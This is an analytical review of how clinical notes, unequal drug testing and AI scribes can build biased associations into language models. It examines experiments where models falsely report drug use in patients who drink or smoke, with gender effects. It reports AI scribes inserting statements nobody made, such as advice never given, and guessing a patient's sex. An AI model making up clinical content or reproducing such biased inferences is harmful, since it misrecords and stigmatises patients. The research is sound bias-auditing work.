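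An invented example shows how copying can affect an unverified entry. A 58-year-old woman who drives a bus arrives at hospital with pneumonia, too confused to answer questions. A neighbour tells the doctor that the driver may have used cocaine years ago.

| Admission | What the clinician does | Entry in the social history | Notes that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Writes down the neighbour's guess | "Possible past cocaine use, per neighbour" | 4 |
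| Second | Copies the entry and shortens it | "Past cocaine use" | 5 |
| Third | Copies it again | "Past cocaine use" | 6 |
| Fourth | Asks her about current use and adds the answer | "Past cocaine use. Denies current drug use" | 5 |

By the end, 20 notes mention cocaine, and 16 of them state the past use as fact. The only evidence is still the neighbour's guess, and nobody has asked the bus driver whether it was true.

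Repetition also increases the entry's influence on training. Pre-training minimises a total error, the sum of −log *p* over every token in the corpus, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A sentence that appears 20 times enters this sum 20 times, so the bus driver's cocaine entry has roughly 20 times as much influence on the model's weights as an entry about a patient whose history appears in one note. If each of the bus driver's notes also mentions her race or her job, the training text repeats that pairing 20 times too.

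Removing duplicate documents before training would not solve the problem, because these are 20 different notes that share a sentence. The number of repeats depends on which types of notes the corpus includes. The free-text release of MIMIC-IV has no daily progress notes and averages about 2.3 discharge summaries per patient. In a corpus like that, the bus driver's entry would appear about four times, once for each admission.

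### What SHAC contains

SHAC, the collection of hand-labelled social histories, is the main source of figures on what social history sections contain. The released version has 4,405 sections, 1,877 from MIMIC-III discharge summaries and 2,528 from the University of Washington and Harborview Medical Centers in Seattle. The original paper, written before the team prepared the corpus for release, gave a total of 4,480, and *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) still uses that number. Experiments on the MIMIC part alone, such as the one by Sakib and colleagues, have at most 1,877 sections.

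Each label begins with a trigger, the word or phrase that names the subject, such as "cocaine" or "smokes". For a substance, the annotator must add the status and can also mark the type, amount, frequency and duration. In the electrician's note, the type of alcohol is beer, the amount is 3 and the frequency is most evenings. Employment and living situation have their own labels, including "on disability" and "homeless".

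Four medical students labelled the notes. On 300 notes that two students labelled independently, they agreed almost perfectly about which of the common subjects a sentence mentioned, with a kappa of 0.94 to 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

Some notes contradict themselves. Lybarger and colleagues show a sentence that records both a patient's denial of drug use and a positive drug test. The annotators labelled these as two separate events, so the contradiction remains in the labels. In another note, one sentence describes smoking and drinking and the next records a denial of substance use.

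The training part of SHAC contains more drug use than ordinary notes do. For 71% of it, the team used software to pick varied sections that an early model found hard to classify. Drug use was 2.5 times as frequent in these as in randomly chosen sections. The test sections are a random sample, so they give a better idea of what clinicians usually write:

| Labelled mentions in the random test notes | MIMIC-III (376 notes) | University of Washington (520 notes) |
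|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 324 | 432 |
| Alcohol | 314 | 404 |
| Drugs | 194 | 481 |
| Share of drug mentions with status "none" | 80% | 57% |

Lybarger and colleagues do not report how many notes mention tobacco, alcohol and drugs together. The 376 notes in the Boston sample contain 194 mentions of drugs, and some notes may have several, so at most 194 notes (52%) mention all three. Tobacco and alcohol usually appear in the Boston social histories, but at least 182 notes (48%) have no drug entry.

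When Sakib and colleagues turned the notes into a test, they put "none" and "unknown" in the same category, so the correct answer is the same whether a patient denied drug use or nobody wrote anything about it. Their percentages fit a set of 367 notes without recorded drug use, of which 221, or about 60%, record past or current drinking or smoking.

The two hospitals' notes also differ in how often they record drug use. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) reports documented drug use in 41.1% of the Washington sections and 19.8% of the Boston sections. The Boston figure includes the specially selected sections. In the random Boston sample, the share is at most about 10%, since only a fifth of the 194 drug mentions are positive. The same paper describes the Washington patients as people with chronic pain. If so, their doctors had reason to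 ask about drugs before prescribing opioids, which would help explain why drugs are mentioned more often than tobacco there.

The released SHAC corpus covers only the three substances, employment and living situation, so researchers cannot use it to study whose race clinicians choose to write down. To compare groups, they have to link the notes to other hospital data, as Sakib's team did for gender.

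### Who gets tested for drugs

There is little evidence on which patients' social histories are left blank. The closest substitute is research on drug testing around childbirth, where hospitals record each patient's race and whether clinicians ordered a test.

*Association of Race With Urine Toxicology Testing Among Pregnant Patients* (Jarlenski, Shroff and colleagues, 2023) covers 37,860 deliveries in a Pennsylvania health system. Staff were supposed to ask every patient about substance use and to order a urine test for specific reasons, such as a recent history of use or few prenatal visits. Among patients with no recorded history of substance use, the probability of a test was 6.9% for Black patients and 4.7% for White patients, after adjustment for age, tobacco use, prenatal care and other factors. Among patients with a recorded history, the adjusted probability was 76.4% for Black patients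 and 68.7% for White patients.

The tests of Black patients were less often positive. The unadjusted counts show what this does to the record:

| Pennsylvania deliveries | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 25% | 10% |
| Positive, as a share of those tested | 40% | 52% |
| Positive, as a share of all patients | 10.1% | 5.4% |

These records contain nearly twice as many positive results per Black patient as per White patient, even though tests of Black patients were less likely to be positive, because Black patients were tested more often. Some of the gap in testing followed from the hospital's rules, since 21% of Black patients and 9% of White patients had a recorded history of substance use. Cannabis accounted for most of that history among Black patients. But earlier differences in who was asked or tested may have affected the recorded histories.

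Some of the positive tests among White patients may have come from addiction treatment. The hospital counted methadone and buprenorphine, which doctors prescribe for opioid addiction, as positive results. Among patients with a history of substance use, 40% of White patients had used opioids, compared with about 8% of Black patients. A lower share of positive tests in one group is often taken as a sign that clinicians tested that group on weaker grounds, but treatment is another possible reason for the difference here.

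A policy change at a Missouri hospital shows how much a recorded rate can depend on testing policy. *Racial Equity in Urine Drug Screening Policies in Labor and Delivery* (Azimi, Trammel and colleagues, 2025) compares the 16 months before October 2022 with the 16 months after. At first, clinicians could order a test because a patient had used cannabis but no other drug, or had received limited prenatal care. The hospital then removed both reasons and required clinicians to select an approved reason for each test.

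| Share of all deliveries | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 23.2% | 11.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Positive for cannabis only | 9.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Positive for other non-prescribed drugs | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

The recorded rate of cannabis use fell by more than 90% because clinicians had largely stopped testing for it. Patients are very unlikely to have given up cannabis on that scale. For the other drugs, the difference between Black and White patients was never significant, and the hospital found almost as many cases with less than a quarter of the tests. The study can't show whether Black patients actually used more cannabis than White patients, because most patients of both races weren't tested.

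At another academic medical centre, with 6,240 births, *A Retrospective Cohort Study of Disparities in Urine Drug Testing* found that Black patients had 2.09 times the odds of White patients of being drug tested during pregnancy, but about the same odds of a positive result (odds ratio 0.95). There was no significant racial difference among the 167 patients whose only test was at delivery.

Clinicians appear to consider more than race when deciding which newborns to test for drugs. In *Incidence of Newborn Drug Testing and Variations by Birthing Parent Race*, the adjusted odds of testing were 1.31 times as high if the parent was Black rather than White, 1.44 times as high with public rather than private insurance, and 3.15 times as high if the parent had a recorded tobacco diagnosis. The odds were 1.55 times as high with an alcohol diagnosis, but this difference was not statistically significant.

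The tobacco result may help explain the shortcut from smoking to drugs. If clinicians look harder for drug use in smokers, they will find more of it, and they will more often miss it in non-smokers. A model trained on the resulting records could learn to infer drug use from smoking partly because clinicians already did.

Clinicians may also question patients unevenly. *Implementing Best Practice When Screening Birthing People for a Substance Use Disorder* explains that professional organisations recommend asking every patient with a validated questionnaire but have not agreed on which one. Individual clinicians and hospitals therefore choose the method, and some have been guided by a patient's race, age or seemingly inadequate prenatal care. The Pennsylvania and Missouri hospitals both had a policy of questioning every patient but still tested unequally.

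All of this research concerns pregnancy and birth. MIMIC-III mostly covers older adults in intensive care, where doctors have other reasons to order a drug test, such as unexplained unconsciousness. The childbirth studies make it plausible that these patients were also checked unequally, but they cannot show how large the difference was or which groups were checked more.

### Equal use, unequal records

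Unequal testing can produce unequal records even if two groups use drugs at the same rate. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people who use drugs. At every visit, clinicians randomly test 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The test is always right, and a positive result stays on the record.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who use drugs | 100 | 100 |
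| Chance of a test at each visit | 20% | 10% |
| Drug users on record after one visit | 20 | 10 |
| Drug users on record after four visits | 59 | 34 |

The recorded rate is *u* × [1 − (1 − *t*)^*n*], where *u* is the true rate of use, *t* the chance of a test at each visit and *n* the number of visits. The part in square brackets is the probability that a drug user has had at least one test. After four visits, the records show drug use in 5.9% of group A and 3.4% of group B, although the true rate is 10% in both.

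Every positive entry in these records is true, but some positive entries are missing, and a model trained on the notes can't detect that. It would therefore learn, wrongly, that drug use is about 1.7 times as common in group A. A researcher who looked only at first-visit test results would find 10% positive in each group, but it is rarely possible to tell from free-text notes who was tested.

Clinicians do not choose which patients to test at random, and their choices can widen the gap. After the Missouri hospital changed its policy, a history of substance use other than cannabis was the most common reason for a test, given in 39.7% of orders. One entry in the record can therefore lead to another test and, if that test is positive, to another entry, and both are repeated when notes are copied.

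Unequal testing can also make a group look healthier than it is. TechTarget's *Medical testing inequities contribute to racial bias in AI* describes research on emergency patients at Michigan Medicine and at Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of the MIMIC records. Among patients matched by sex, age, medical complaint and triage score (the emergency department's rating of urgency), White patients received medical tests at a 4.5% higher rate than Black patients. If a developer counts untested patients as healthy, a model trained on those records will underestimate illness among Black patients.

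The same team, from the University of Michigan, tested a correction on simulated data in which they had relabelled some sick patients as untested and healthy. Their algorithm used vital signs, race and other facts to estimate which untested patients were probably ill. With this correction, a model identified sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, about as accurately as a model trained on data without the false labels. The correction would be harder to apply to social histories, because no vital sign reliably shows that someone used cocaine last year.

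### Drafts by AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note, which the clinician edits and signs. Several studies from 2026 examine these drafts but include little about the social history, so most of the evidence comes from other parts of the note.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 drafted sections with the versions that clinicians signed at the University of California, Irvine. The sections covered the present illness, physical examination, test results, and assessment and plan. They searched both versions for 251 stigmatising terms and found at least one in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions. Clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them.

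The rates mean little because the list is very broad. "Control" made up about a third of the matches in the drafts, and it presumably often referred to blood pressure or blood sugar. The edits to the drafts are more informative. Clinicians added "states" 1,176 times and "apparently" 853 times, both of which can cast doubt on a patient's account. They added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and added "alcoholic" 90 times and removed it 26 times.

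The drafts therefore had fewer of these words than the finished notes, but the scribe software may not have softened anything, because a doctor is unlikely to say "poor historian" in front of the patient. Zhou and colleagues did not include the recordings in their comparison, and they did not break the results down by race or sex.

Scribes can also add things that nobody said. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and used AI models to check the 565 notes that resulted. They found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the notes. Twenty of the findings, from eight consultations, were about advice the clinician never gave or negative answers to questions nobody asked. An invented "denies drug use" would be the same kind of error, though the paper gives no separate count for substance use.

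The scribes also sometimes guessed a patient's sex. One patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". The scribes had no access to a patient record in this test, whereas a hospital's system would usually supply the sex. The overall error rate depends heavily on the checker's instructions. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

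An AI scribe can introduce "denies" into a note without inventing the patient's answer. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes a case in which a clinician asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the draft said that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with the translation, but the paper warns that such wording may suggest that the clinician assessed a symptom more explicitly than they did, or asked a question they never asked.

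AI scribes also leave things out. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that their notes were generally longer than doctors' notes but recorded fewer details of symptoms. Summaries were worse for patients who switched between languages, which could make some migrants' records less complete. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that thoroughness was among the scribes' weakest points.

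If the clinician never mentions drugs, an accurate AI scribe would leave drug use out of the social history, whereas a template might have supplied a denial. Future training text would then contain fewer false denials and more gaps. MIMIC-III is unaffected because its notes end in 2012, long before hospitals began using AI scribes.

AI systems other than scribes also write notes. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examines how AI-written notes affect the models that later read them. In the study, researchers had a model summarise patients' existing charts and instructed it to keep uncertain findings uncertain and negated findings negated. Under the same rule, the clinician at the bus driver's second admission would have kept the word "possible" in the driver's record.

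## An experiment on drug use inferred from alcohol and smoking

Records that link drinking and smoking with drug use could teach a model to report drug use in patients who only drink or smoke. Sakib and colleagues tested several models for this error, using social histories from the Boston part of SHAC. All the models made it, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the error comes from the mentions of alcohol and smoking, or where the models learned it.

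### The task and the models

Each model had to classify a patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown, in two steps. It first received the note with an instruction to copy all text about drugs, or to answer "none" if there wasn't any. It then answered a multiple-choice question about whether the use in each copied phrase was current, past or absent. In the electrician's note, a model should copy "drug use" from "Denies illicit drug use" and then choose "none".

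The researchers ran four open models on a university server: Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen-72B from Alibaba, and Med42-70B, a version of Llama 3 adapted for medicine. The number in each name is roughly how many billions of weights the model has. All four date from 2024 and are far behind today's best models.

Sakib and colleagues measured the false positive rate, counting both "current" and "past" as positive. They chose this measure because a false record of drug use can lead staff to stigmatise a patient. They calculated the rate separately for notes that recorded past or current drinking and for all other notes, and did the same for smoking. The other notes included both those in which the patient denied the habit and those that didn't mention it.

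With no examples in the prompt, Llama-70B wrongly reported drug use in 66.21% of the drinkers' notes and 28.83% of the others. It did the same in 61.11% of the smokers' notes and 29.76% of the others.

Many of the drinkers also smoked, so the two comparisons overlap. The published percentages, which fit a total of 367 notes, are detailed enough to separate the groups:

| Habits recorded in the note | Notes | Wrongly labelled as drug use |
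|---|---|---|
| Drinking and smoking | 86 | 63 (73%) |
| Drinking only | 59 | 33 (56%) |
| Smoking only | 76 | 36 (47%) |
| Neither | 146 | 28 (19%) |

The error rate is much higher when a note records only drinking or only smoking than when it records neither, and it is highest when the note records both. The model also did badly overall, with errors in 160 of the 367 notes (44%). The notes are not that hard to read, since a far smaller program that Lybarger and colleagues trained on SHAC in 2020 scored an F1 of 0.90 for drug status in the Boston test notes.

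### Examples, warnings and written reasoning

Sakib and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors. They gave Llama-70B three worked examples in one run and up to eight in another. They also warned the model never to assume that one behaviour implies another, and told it to extract only what the note stated and to answer "none" if the information was missing. Their chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to read the note, identify the relevant information, consider the examples and explain its reasoning before it answered. They also fine-tuned the 8B model on the Boston notes.

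| False positive rate (%) | Drinking recorded | No drinking recorded | Smoking recorded | No smoking recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 66.21 | 28.83 | 61.11 | 29.76 |
| Llama-70B, three examples | 48.28 | 11.71 | 36.42 | 18.05 |
| Llama-70B, up to eight examples | 45.52 | 10.81 | 30.25 | 20.00 |
| Llama-70B, warning | 40.69 | 5.41 | 29.63 | 11.22 |
| Llama-70B, chain-of-thought | 33.79 | 6.76 | 25.93 | 10.73 |
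| Llama-8B, before fine-tuning | 73.10 | 37.39 | 74.07 | 33.66 |
| Llama-8B, after fine-tuning | 32.41 | 12.16 | 36.42 | 7.32 |

Three examples made Llama-70B more accurate for everyone, apparently by teaching it how to do the task. They hardly changed the gap between drinkers and non-drinkers, which went from 37.4 percentage points to 36.6, but they cut the gap for smoking from 31.4 points to 18.4.

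Chain-of-thought prompting gave the lowest error rate for drinkers, 32 points below the prompt with no examples, which is the comparison Sakib and colleagues make. A fairer comparison is with the three-example prompt, because their chain-of-thought prompt builds on it. That prompt's error rate was 48.28%, so the written reasoning accounts for a fall of about 14 points. With chain-of-thought, the model was still five times as likely to make the error in a drinker's note as in another patient's.

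The remedies worked unevenly on the other models. Given three examples, Med42 had the widest gap of all, with errors in 66.90% of drinkers' notes and 16.22% of the rest. The warning barely helped, with error rates of 62.76% and 16.67%, while chain-of-thought lowered the rates to 48.28% and 6.76%.

With three examples, Qwen wrongly reported drug use in 62.76% of drinkers' notes and 46.85% of the others. Its rates for smokers and non-smokers were nearly equal, at 53.09% and 53.17%. These figures show no shortcut from smoking, although Sakib and colleagues write that the shortcuts persist across all the models. With chain-of-thought, Qwen's rates fell to 28.97% for drinkers and 19.82% for the rest.

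Telling a model to answer "none" when in doubt will lower the false positive rate, but it may also make the model overlook a patient whose note says "cocaine remote". Sakib and colleagues report no measure of missed cases, so a hospital could not use their results to choose between the remedies.

### Deleting the words about alcohol

Drinkers' notes may differ from other notes in ways besides mentioning alcohol, and those differences could explain their higher error rate. To test whether the mentions cause errors, Sakib and colleagues deleted them and ran the models again. With Llama-70B and no examples, the error rate in drinkers' notes fell from 66.21% to 55.17%. The researchers take this as confirmation that the mentions cause false reports of drug use.

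The fall is evidence that the words matter, but it is small. The rate in the other notes also fell, from 28.83% to 25.23%, presumably because many of them contained a denial of alcohol that the researchers also deleted. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed by only a fifth, from 37.4 points to 29.9. Deleting the mentions of smoking had even less effect on the gap between smokers and non-smokers, which narrowed from 31.4 points to 30.5. The rate fell from 61.11% to 56.79% for smokers and from 29.76% to 26.34% for non-smokers.

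The share of the alcohol gap that closed varied between models:

| Gap between drinkers and others (percentage points) | Full notes | Alcohol mentions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 37.4 | 29.9 |
| Med42-70B, three examples | 50.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 15.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 20.3 | 14.7 |

For Llama-70B with three examples, the rate in drinkers' notes fell from 48.28% to 38.62%. The published rates for the other groups in that run imply two different totals, so the change in the gap is uncertain.

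The test also lacked a control. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why experiments that edit prompts need one. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the answers given by the model DeepSeek-R1. Rewording one sentence while keeping its meaning changed 14.1%. A researcher who ran only the gender swap could have attributed all of the changes to gender, even though rewording changed almost as many answers.

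Random instability alone probably doesn't explain Sakib's result, because it should lower a high error rate and raise a low one, whereas Llama-70B's rates fell for both drinkers and non-drinkers. But the rates could also have fallen because a shorter note gives a model less to misread. To separate the effect of removing information about alcohol from the effect of shortening the note, the researchers would have had to delete an equal number of unrelated words, such as those about the patient's job, and compare the results.

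### Why most of the gap remained

The deletion may have been incomplete. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers deleted everything about a habit or only its trigger, which in SHAC is often a single word. In an invented example from Sakib and colleagues, the patient "occasionally uses alcohol". Deleting the trigger, "alcohol", leaves "occasionally uses", and a reader might well guess that the missing word is a drug. In the electrician's note, deleting "Drinks" would leave "3 beers most evenings". If the researchers deleted only the triggers, the test underestimates the effect of alcohol.

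Each run also left mentions of the other habit in the notes. Of the 145 drinkers, 59% also smoked, compared with 34% of the other patients, so drinkers' notes still mentioned smoking more often after the alcohol mentions were deleted. Smoking can explain only part of the remaining gap. Among patients who did not smoke, Llama-70B still made the error in 24 of 59 drinkers' notes (41%) after the deletion, compared with 23 of 146 notes that recorded neither habit (16%).

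The models may simply have counted alcohol and tobacco as drugs. The instruction in the first step was to extract all "Drug" text, and the example in the paper does not define the word. Pharmacologists would call both alcohol and nicotine drugs. A model that copied "beers" would then have to say whether the use was current, past or absent, and "current" would be correct for beer. That answer would count as a false report of drug use, although the model had inferred nothing about cocaine or heroin. Worked examples should correct such a misunderstanding, and they did lower the error rates. The phrases that the models copied in the first step would show how often this happened, but the published rates combine both steps.

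The length and detail of a note may also affect how often a model mistakenly infers drug use. The Boston social histories average 39 words. A note that records no drinking may be very short, perhaps mentioning only that the patient is retired and lives with his wife, and contain little that a model could mistake for drug use. A drinker's note includes at least one habit, and often amounts, dates and attempts to quit. In the 2022 competition on SHAC, Lybarger and colleagues found that even the best programs made more errors when a note contained several entries of the same kind, and that such notes tended to describe more serious problems. Comparing drinkers' and non-drinkers' notes of similar length would test this explanation.

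Notes on patients who drink probably also word the denial of drug use differently, since a template's stock denial does not fit these patients. The programs in the competition were best at recognising "none", because clinicians write it briefly and in similar words. Past and current use were harder to recognise, and drug use was harder than alcohol or tobacco because clinicians describe it in so many ways. One example is "smokes MJ", meaning marijuana, where "smokes" could just as well refer to tobacco. Drinkers' notes could also contain other cues to drug use that the deletion did not remove, such as homelessness or a stay in prison.

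The category "none/unknown" combines denied and unmentioned drug use, which could also produce a gap. Suppose a model ignores alcohol, but wrongly reports drug use in 10% of notes that record a denial and 80% of notes that don't mention drugs. If 80% of drinkers' notes and 27% of the others didn't mention drugs, the model's error rates would be 66% and 29%, almost exactly those of Llama-70B. The real difference between the two groups of notes is probably much smaller, since those without recorded drinking include some that mention no substances. But even a modest difference would account for part of the gap, and separate error rates for denied and unmentioned drug use would show how large that part is.

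Some of the labels may also be wrong. The random test sample from Boston has about 39 mentions of past or current drug use in fewer than 380 notes, so it can hardly contain 367 notes without any. Either Sakib and colleagues included notes from elsewhere in the corpus, or they counted some drug users as non-users, in which case some of the supposed errors were correct answers. SHAC also contains labelling mistakes. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* reports a manual check of 100 notes, in which 23 of 78 apparent errors were faults in the labels or the scoring. Most of these faults concerned missing details and disputed categories.

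If the deletion was incomplete, or if alcohol was treated as a drug, words about drinking matter more than the fall to 55.17% suggests. They matter less if length, phrasing or silence about drugs explains part of the fall. The experiment shows that these models over-report drug use in notes on patients who drink, but not how much of the excess comes from using alcohol as a shortcut.

### Where the association came from

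Sakib and colleagues write that the biases "likely stem from the pre-training phase" and later attribute them to medical documentation as well. They tested neither explanation, since they did not examine any training text or compare models trained on different text. They correctly point out that the errors resemble known prejudices among clinicians, but a model could have picked up the same prejudices from newspapers or internet forums.

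The best evidence on the origin of this tendency comes from fine-tuning Llama-8B. The model made the error in 73.10% of drinkers' notes and 37.39% of the others before fine-tuning, so it did not learn the tendency from that step. Access to MIMIC is restricted, so it probably was not in Meta's training data. The association most likely came from other text, possibly medical papers, web pages or notes from other sources. This is an argument by elimination, and it assumes that the gap between drinkers' notes and the others reflects an association.

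Fine-tuning reduced the gap for alcohol from 35.7 percentage points to 20.3 and the gap for smoking from 40.4 to 29.1. In relative terms, however, the imbalance grew. The untuned model was about twice as likely to make the error in a smoker's note as in a non-smoker's, and the fine-tuned model was five times as likely. The fine-tuned model's error rate for smokers, 36.42%, was the same as that of Llama-70B given three examples, although Sakib and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as an improvement.

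The remaining gap has several possible explanations. The training may have been too light to remove what the model had learned earlier. It took about three hours on two processors and used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Sakib and colleagues favour this kind of explanation when they write of deep-rooted associations from pre-training.

The model could also have learned the association again from the fine-tuning notes. SHAC's creators selected these notes in a way that made drug use, and the use of several substances together, more common than in ordinary notes. The association would then come partly from that selection, so the Boston clinicians would not be solely to blame for it. If drinkers' notes are harder to read, a gap would remain after any amount of fine-tuning.

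A better test would fine-tune one copy of the model on ordinary notes and another on notes selected so that drinkers and non-drinkers used drugs equally often. If the gap disappeared only in the second copy, the correlation between drinking and drug use in the ordinary notes would be sustaining it. If the gap remained in both, earlier training or the difficulty of the notes would be the more likely cause.

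The comparison between Med42 and Llama-70B is weaker evidence. With the same number of examples, the gap was 50.7 points for Med42, the medical model, and 36.6 for Llama-70B, the general one. This suggests that medical text may have strengthened the association, but medical training is not the only difference between the models, because Med42 is an adaptation of Llama 3 and Sakib and colleagues compared it with Llama 3.1.

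### Men and women

With no examples, Llama-70B wrongly reported drug use in 71.15% of the notes about men who drank and 53.66% of those about women who drank. Among smokers, the rates were 66.67% for men and 50.88% for women. The fine-tuned 8B model had lower rates but similar gaps between men and women. Its rates for drinkers were 36.54% for men and 21.95% for women.

These differences are based on few patients. The percentages are consistent with 104 men and 41 women who drank, of whom Llama-70B mislabelled 74 men and 22 women. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between men and women runs from about zero to 35 percentage points. Sakib and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests.

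In the paper's table, Qwen erred more often on women who drank (68.29%) than on men who drank (60.58%). This contradicts the paper's statement that the gender bias persists across model architectures, and the text does not discuss it. The difference amounts to about three women, however, and could easily be chance. Among smokers, Qwen erred more often on men (55.24%) than on women (49.12%).

It is also unclear whether the models responded to gender. If Llama-70B treated being male as a sign of drug use, it should also have made more errors about men than women among patients who did not drink. Without examples, it made slightly fewer (28.42% for men and 29.13% for women). Men who drink may also smoke more often or drink more heavily than women who drink, and their notes may describe their drinking at greater length. The paper gives rates by gender for patients who both drank and smoked, which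 might have helped to settle this, but the figures cannot all be correct. Llama-70B's rate for the whole group should fall between the rates for women (81.82%) and men (84.62%), but it is given as 73.26%.

There is better evidence that models connect the same habits with men when they infer gender from the habits. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, took 958 social histories from a French hospital and removed the grammatical clues to gender. They then asked nine models to guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for uncertain. In several models, tobacco and alcohol use raised the odds of a male guess, with odds ratios from 1.02 (almost no effect) to 3.19. The three medically adapted models, including a version of Med42, leaned slightly further towards one gender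 than the general models they came from.

More men than women drink and smoke in most countries, so these guesses may reflect a true association. The prompt also asked for a prediction, although the models could have answered "uncertain" every time. When Ngo and colleagues told a Qwen model to ignore linguistic signs of gender, it answered "uncertain" for all 100 notes in the trial. The study makes it plausible that "he" and "drinks" reinforce each other when a model reads a note, but it doesn't show that together they lead a model to report drug use falsely.

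### Adding race and gender to a sentence

Replacing "he" with "she" in the Boston notes would have tested the effect of gender more directly. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) made changes of this kind to sentences about patients, for race as well as gender. Their models were built to identify employment, housing, transport, parenthood, relationships and social support, not drug use.

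The researchers could not send real patient notes to ChatGPT, so they used sentences that an earlier version of ChatGPT had written. GPT-4 then added a race or ethnicity, and usually a gender, changing "widower" to "Hispanic widower", for example. After a manual check, 419 sentences remained for a test on any social fact and 253 for a test on adverse ones, such as unemployment or lack of transport. The researchers counted how often a model's labels for a sentence changed when the words were added.

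| Share of sentences whose label changed | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Any social fact | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Adverse social facts | 9.9% | 18.2% |

Flan-T5 is an open model from Google, much smaller than ChatGPT. Guevara and colleagues had fine-tuned it on notes about cancer patients in Boston. Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers interpret them as a sign that the fine-tuned models are less biased.

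Guevara's comparison may show only that the fine-tuned models give steadier answers, not that they are less biased, because the researchers did not test how often the labels changed after a harmless edit. A model that changes 21.5% of its labels when someone adds "Asian woman" might change nearly as many when someone adds "local" or "retired". Yang and colleagues tested for this problem in MedPerturb, a medical benchmark whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text. When they compared those effects with the effects of harmless rewording, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about 6 at the usual 5% threshold. The method can find bias where it exists, since it detected a clear gender effect when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

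Comparing one inserted description with another avoids most of this problem, because both versions of the sentence contain an edit. In the test for any social fact, ChatGPT changed its label significantly more often after a female description was inserted than after a male one (p = 0.01). No other comparison of this kind was significant. Hispanic descriptions changed the most labels in the test for any social fact, and Black descriptions changed the most in the test for adverse facts, but the differences between racial groups could be due to chance because the tests used so few sentences.

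A changed label is also a less specific measure than a false positive, because a label may change from wrong to right. The total number of changes does not show whether a model finds more or less hardship in sentences about Black patients. Guevara's experiment gives some evidence that ChatGPT responded to gender in social history text, but it gives only inconclusive evidence on race and none on drug use.

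### Newer models

No published study appears to repeat Sakib's experiment on models released in 2026. The closest work is *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, an April 2026 paper that tested two models from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on SHAC notes from Boston and Washington. Both models write out reasoning before they answer. The prompt included the full instructions given to SHAC's human annotators and 50 worked examples. Each model processed every note three times, and the majority answer was used.

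Drug use was the hardest category for both models:

| Drug entries in the SHAC test notes | Share of extracted details that were correct | Share of labelled details found |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.9% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4% | 68.8% |

These percentages cover all the details of drug use, including type, amount and denials, so they cannot be converted into false positive rates. The paper also doesn't report results separately for drinkers and non-drinkers, or for men and women, so either model could still be inferring drug use from alcohol use.

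Even so, o4-mini omitted details more often than it gave false ones. In the manual check of 100 notes, it often took the text too literally. For example, it recorded a patient as homeless if the note used that word, but not if the note described the patient as "on the streets". It had been prompted to include only what was in the text, and Sakib and colleagues gave Llama-70B a similar warning. A model that strictly follows such an instruction should be less likely to infer drug use from the electrician's beer, but more likely to miss drug use that a clinician described indirectly.

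## Models trained on hospital notes

Sakib and colleagues could not trace the link between drinking and drug use to any particular text. But researchers who train a model on hospital notes can test the model before and after training. Few have made that comparison, and the clearest results are about gender, not race or drug use.

### Filling in a patient's gender

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) made the comparison in *Hurtful Words* using BERT, a type of language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas today's chatbots learn to predict the next word. It is also tiny by current standards, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers started from SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and continued its pre-training on the hospital notes in MIMIC-III.

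The researchers tested both models on sentences such as "this is a 50 yo ___ with a hx of heroin addiction", where "yo" means "year-old" and "hx" means "history". They recorded the probability that each model gave to male and female words in the blank. MIMIC-III has more men than women, so a model trained on it might give male words a higher probability in any sentence. To allow for this, they used the score log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability of a word in the full sentence and *p*₀ is its probability with the medical condition hidden.

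If a model gives "man" a probability of 20% without the condition and 30% with it, the score is log(1.5), or 0.41. If the probability fell from 20% to 10% instead, the score would be −0.69. A score of zero means the condition makes no difference.

| Topic of the sentences | Male words, before notes | Female words, before notes | Male words, after notes | Female words, after notes | Men among MIMIC patients with this topic in their notes |
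|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 0.202 | 0.313 | 0.021 | −0.515 | 57.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.100 | 0.251 | 0.205 | −0.865 | 56.3% |
| HIV | 0.129 | 0.317 | 0.616 | −1.247 | 64.6% |
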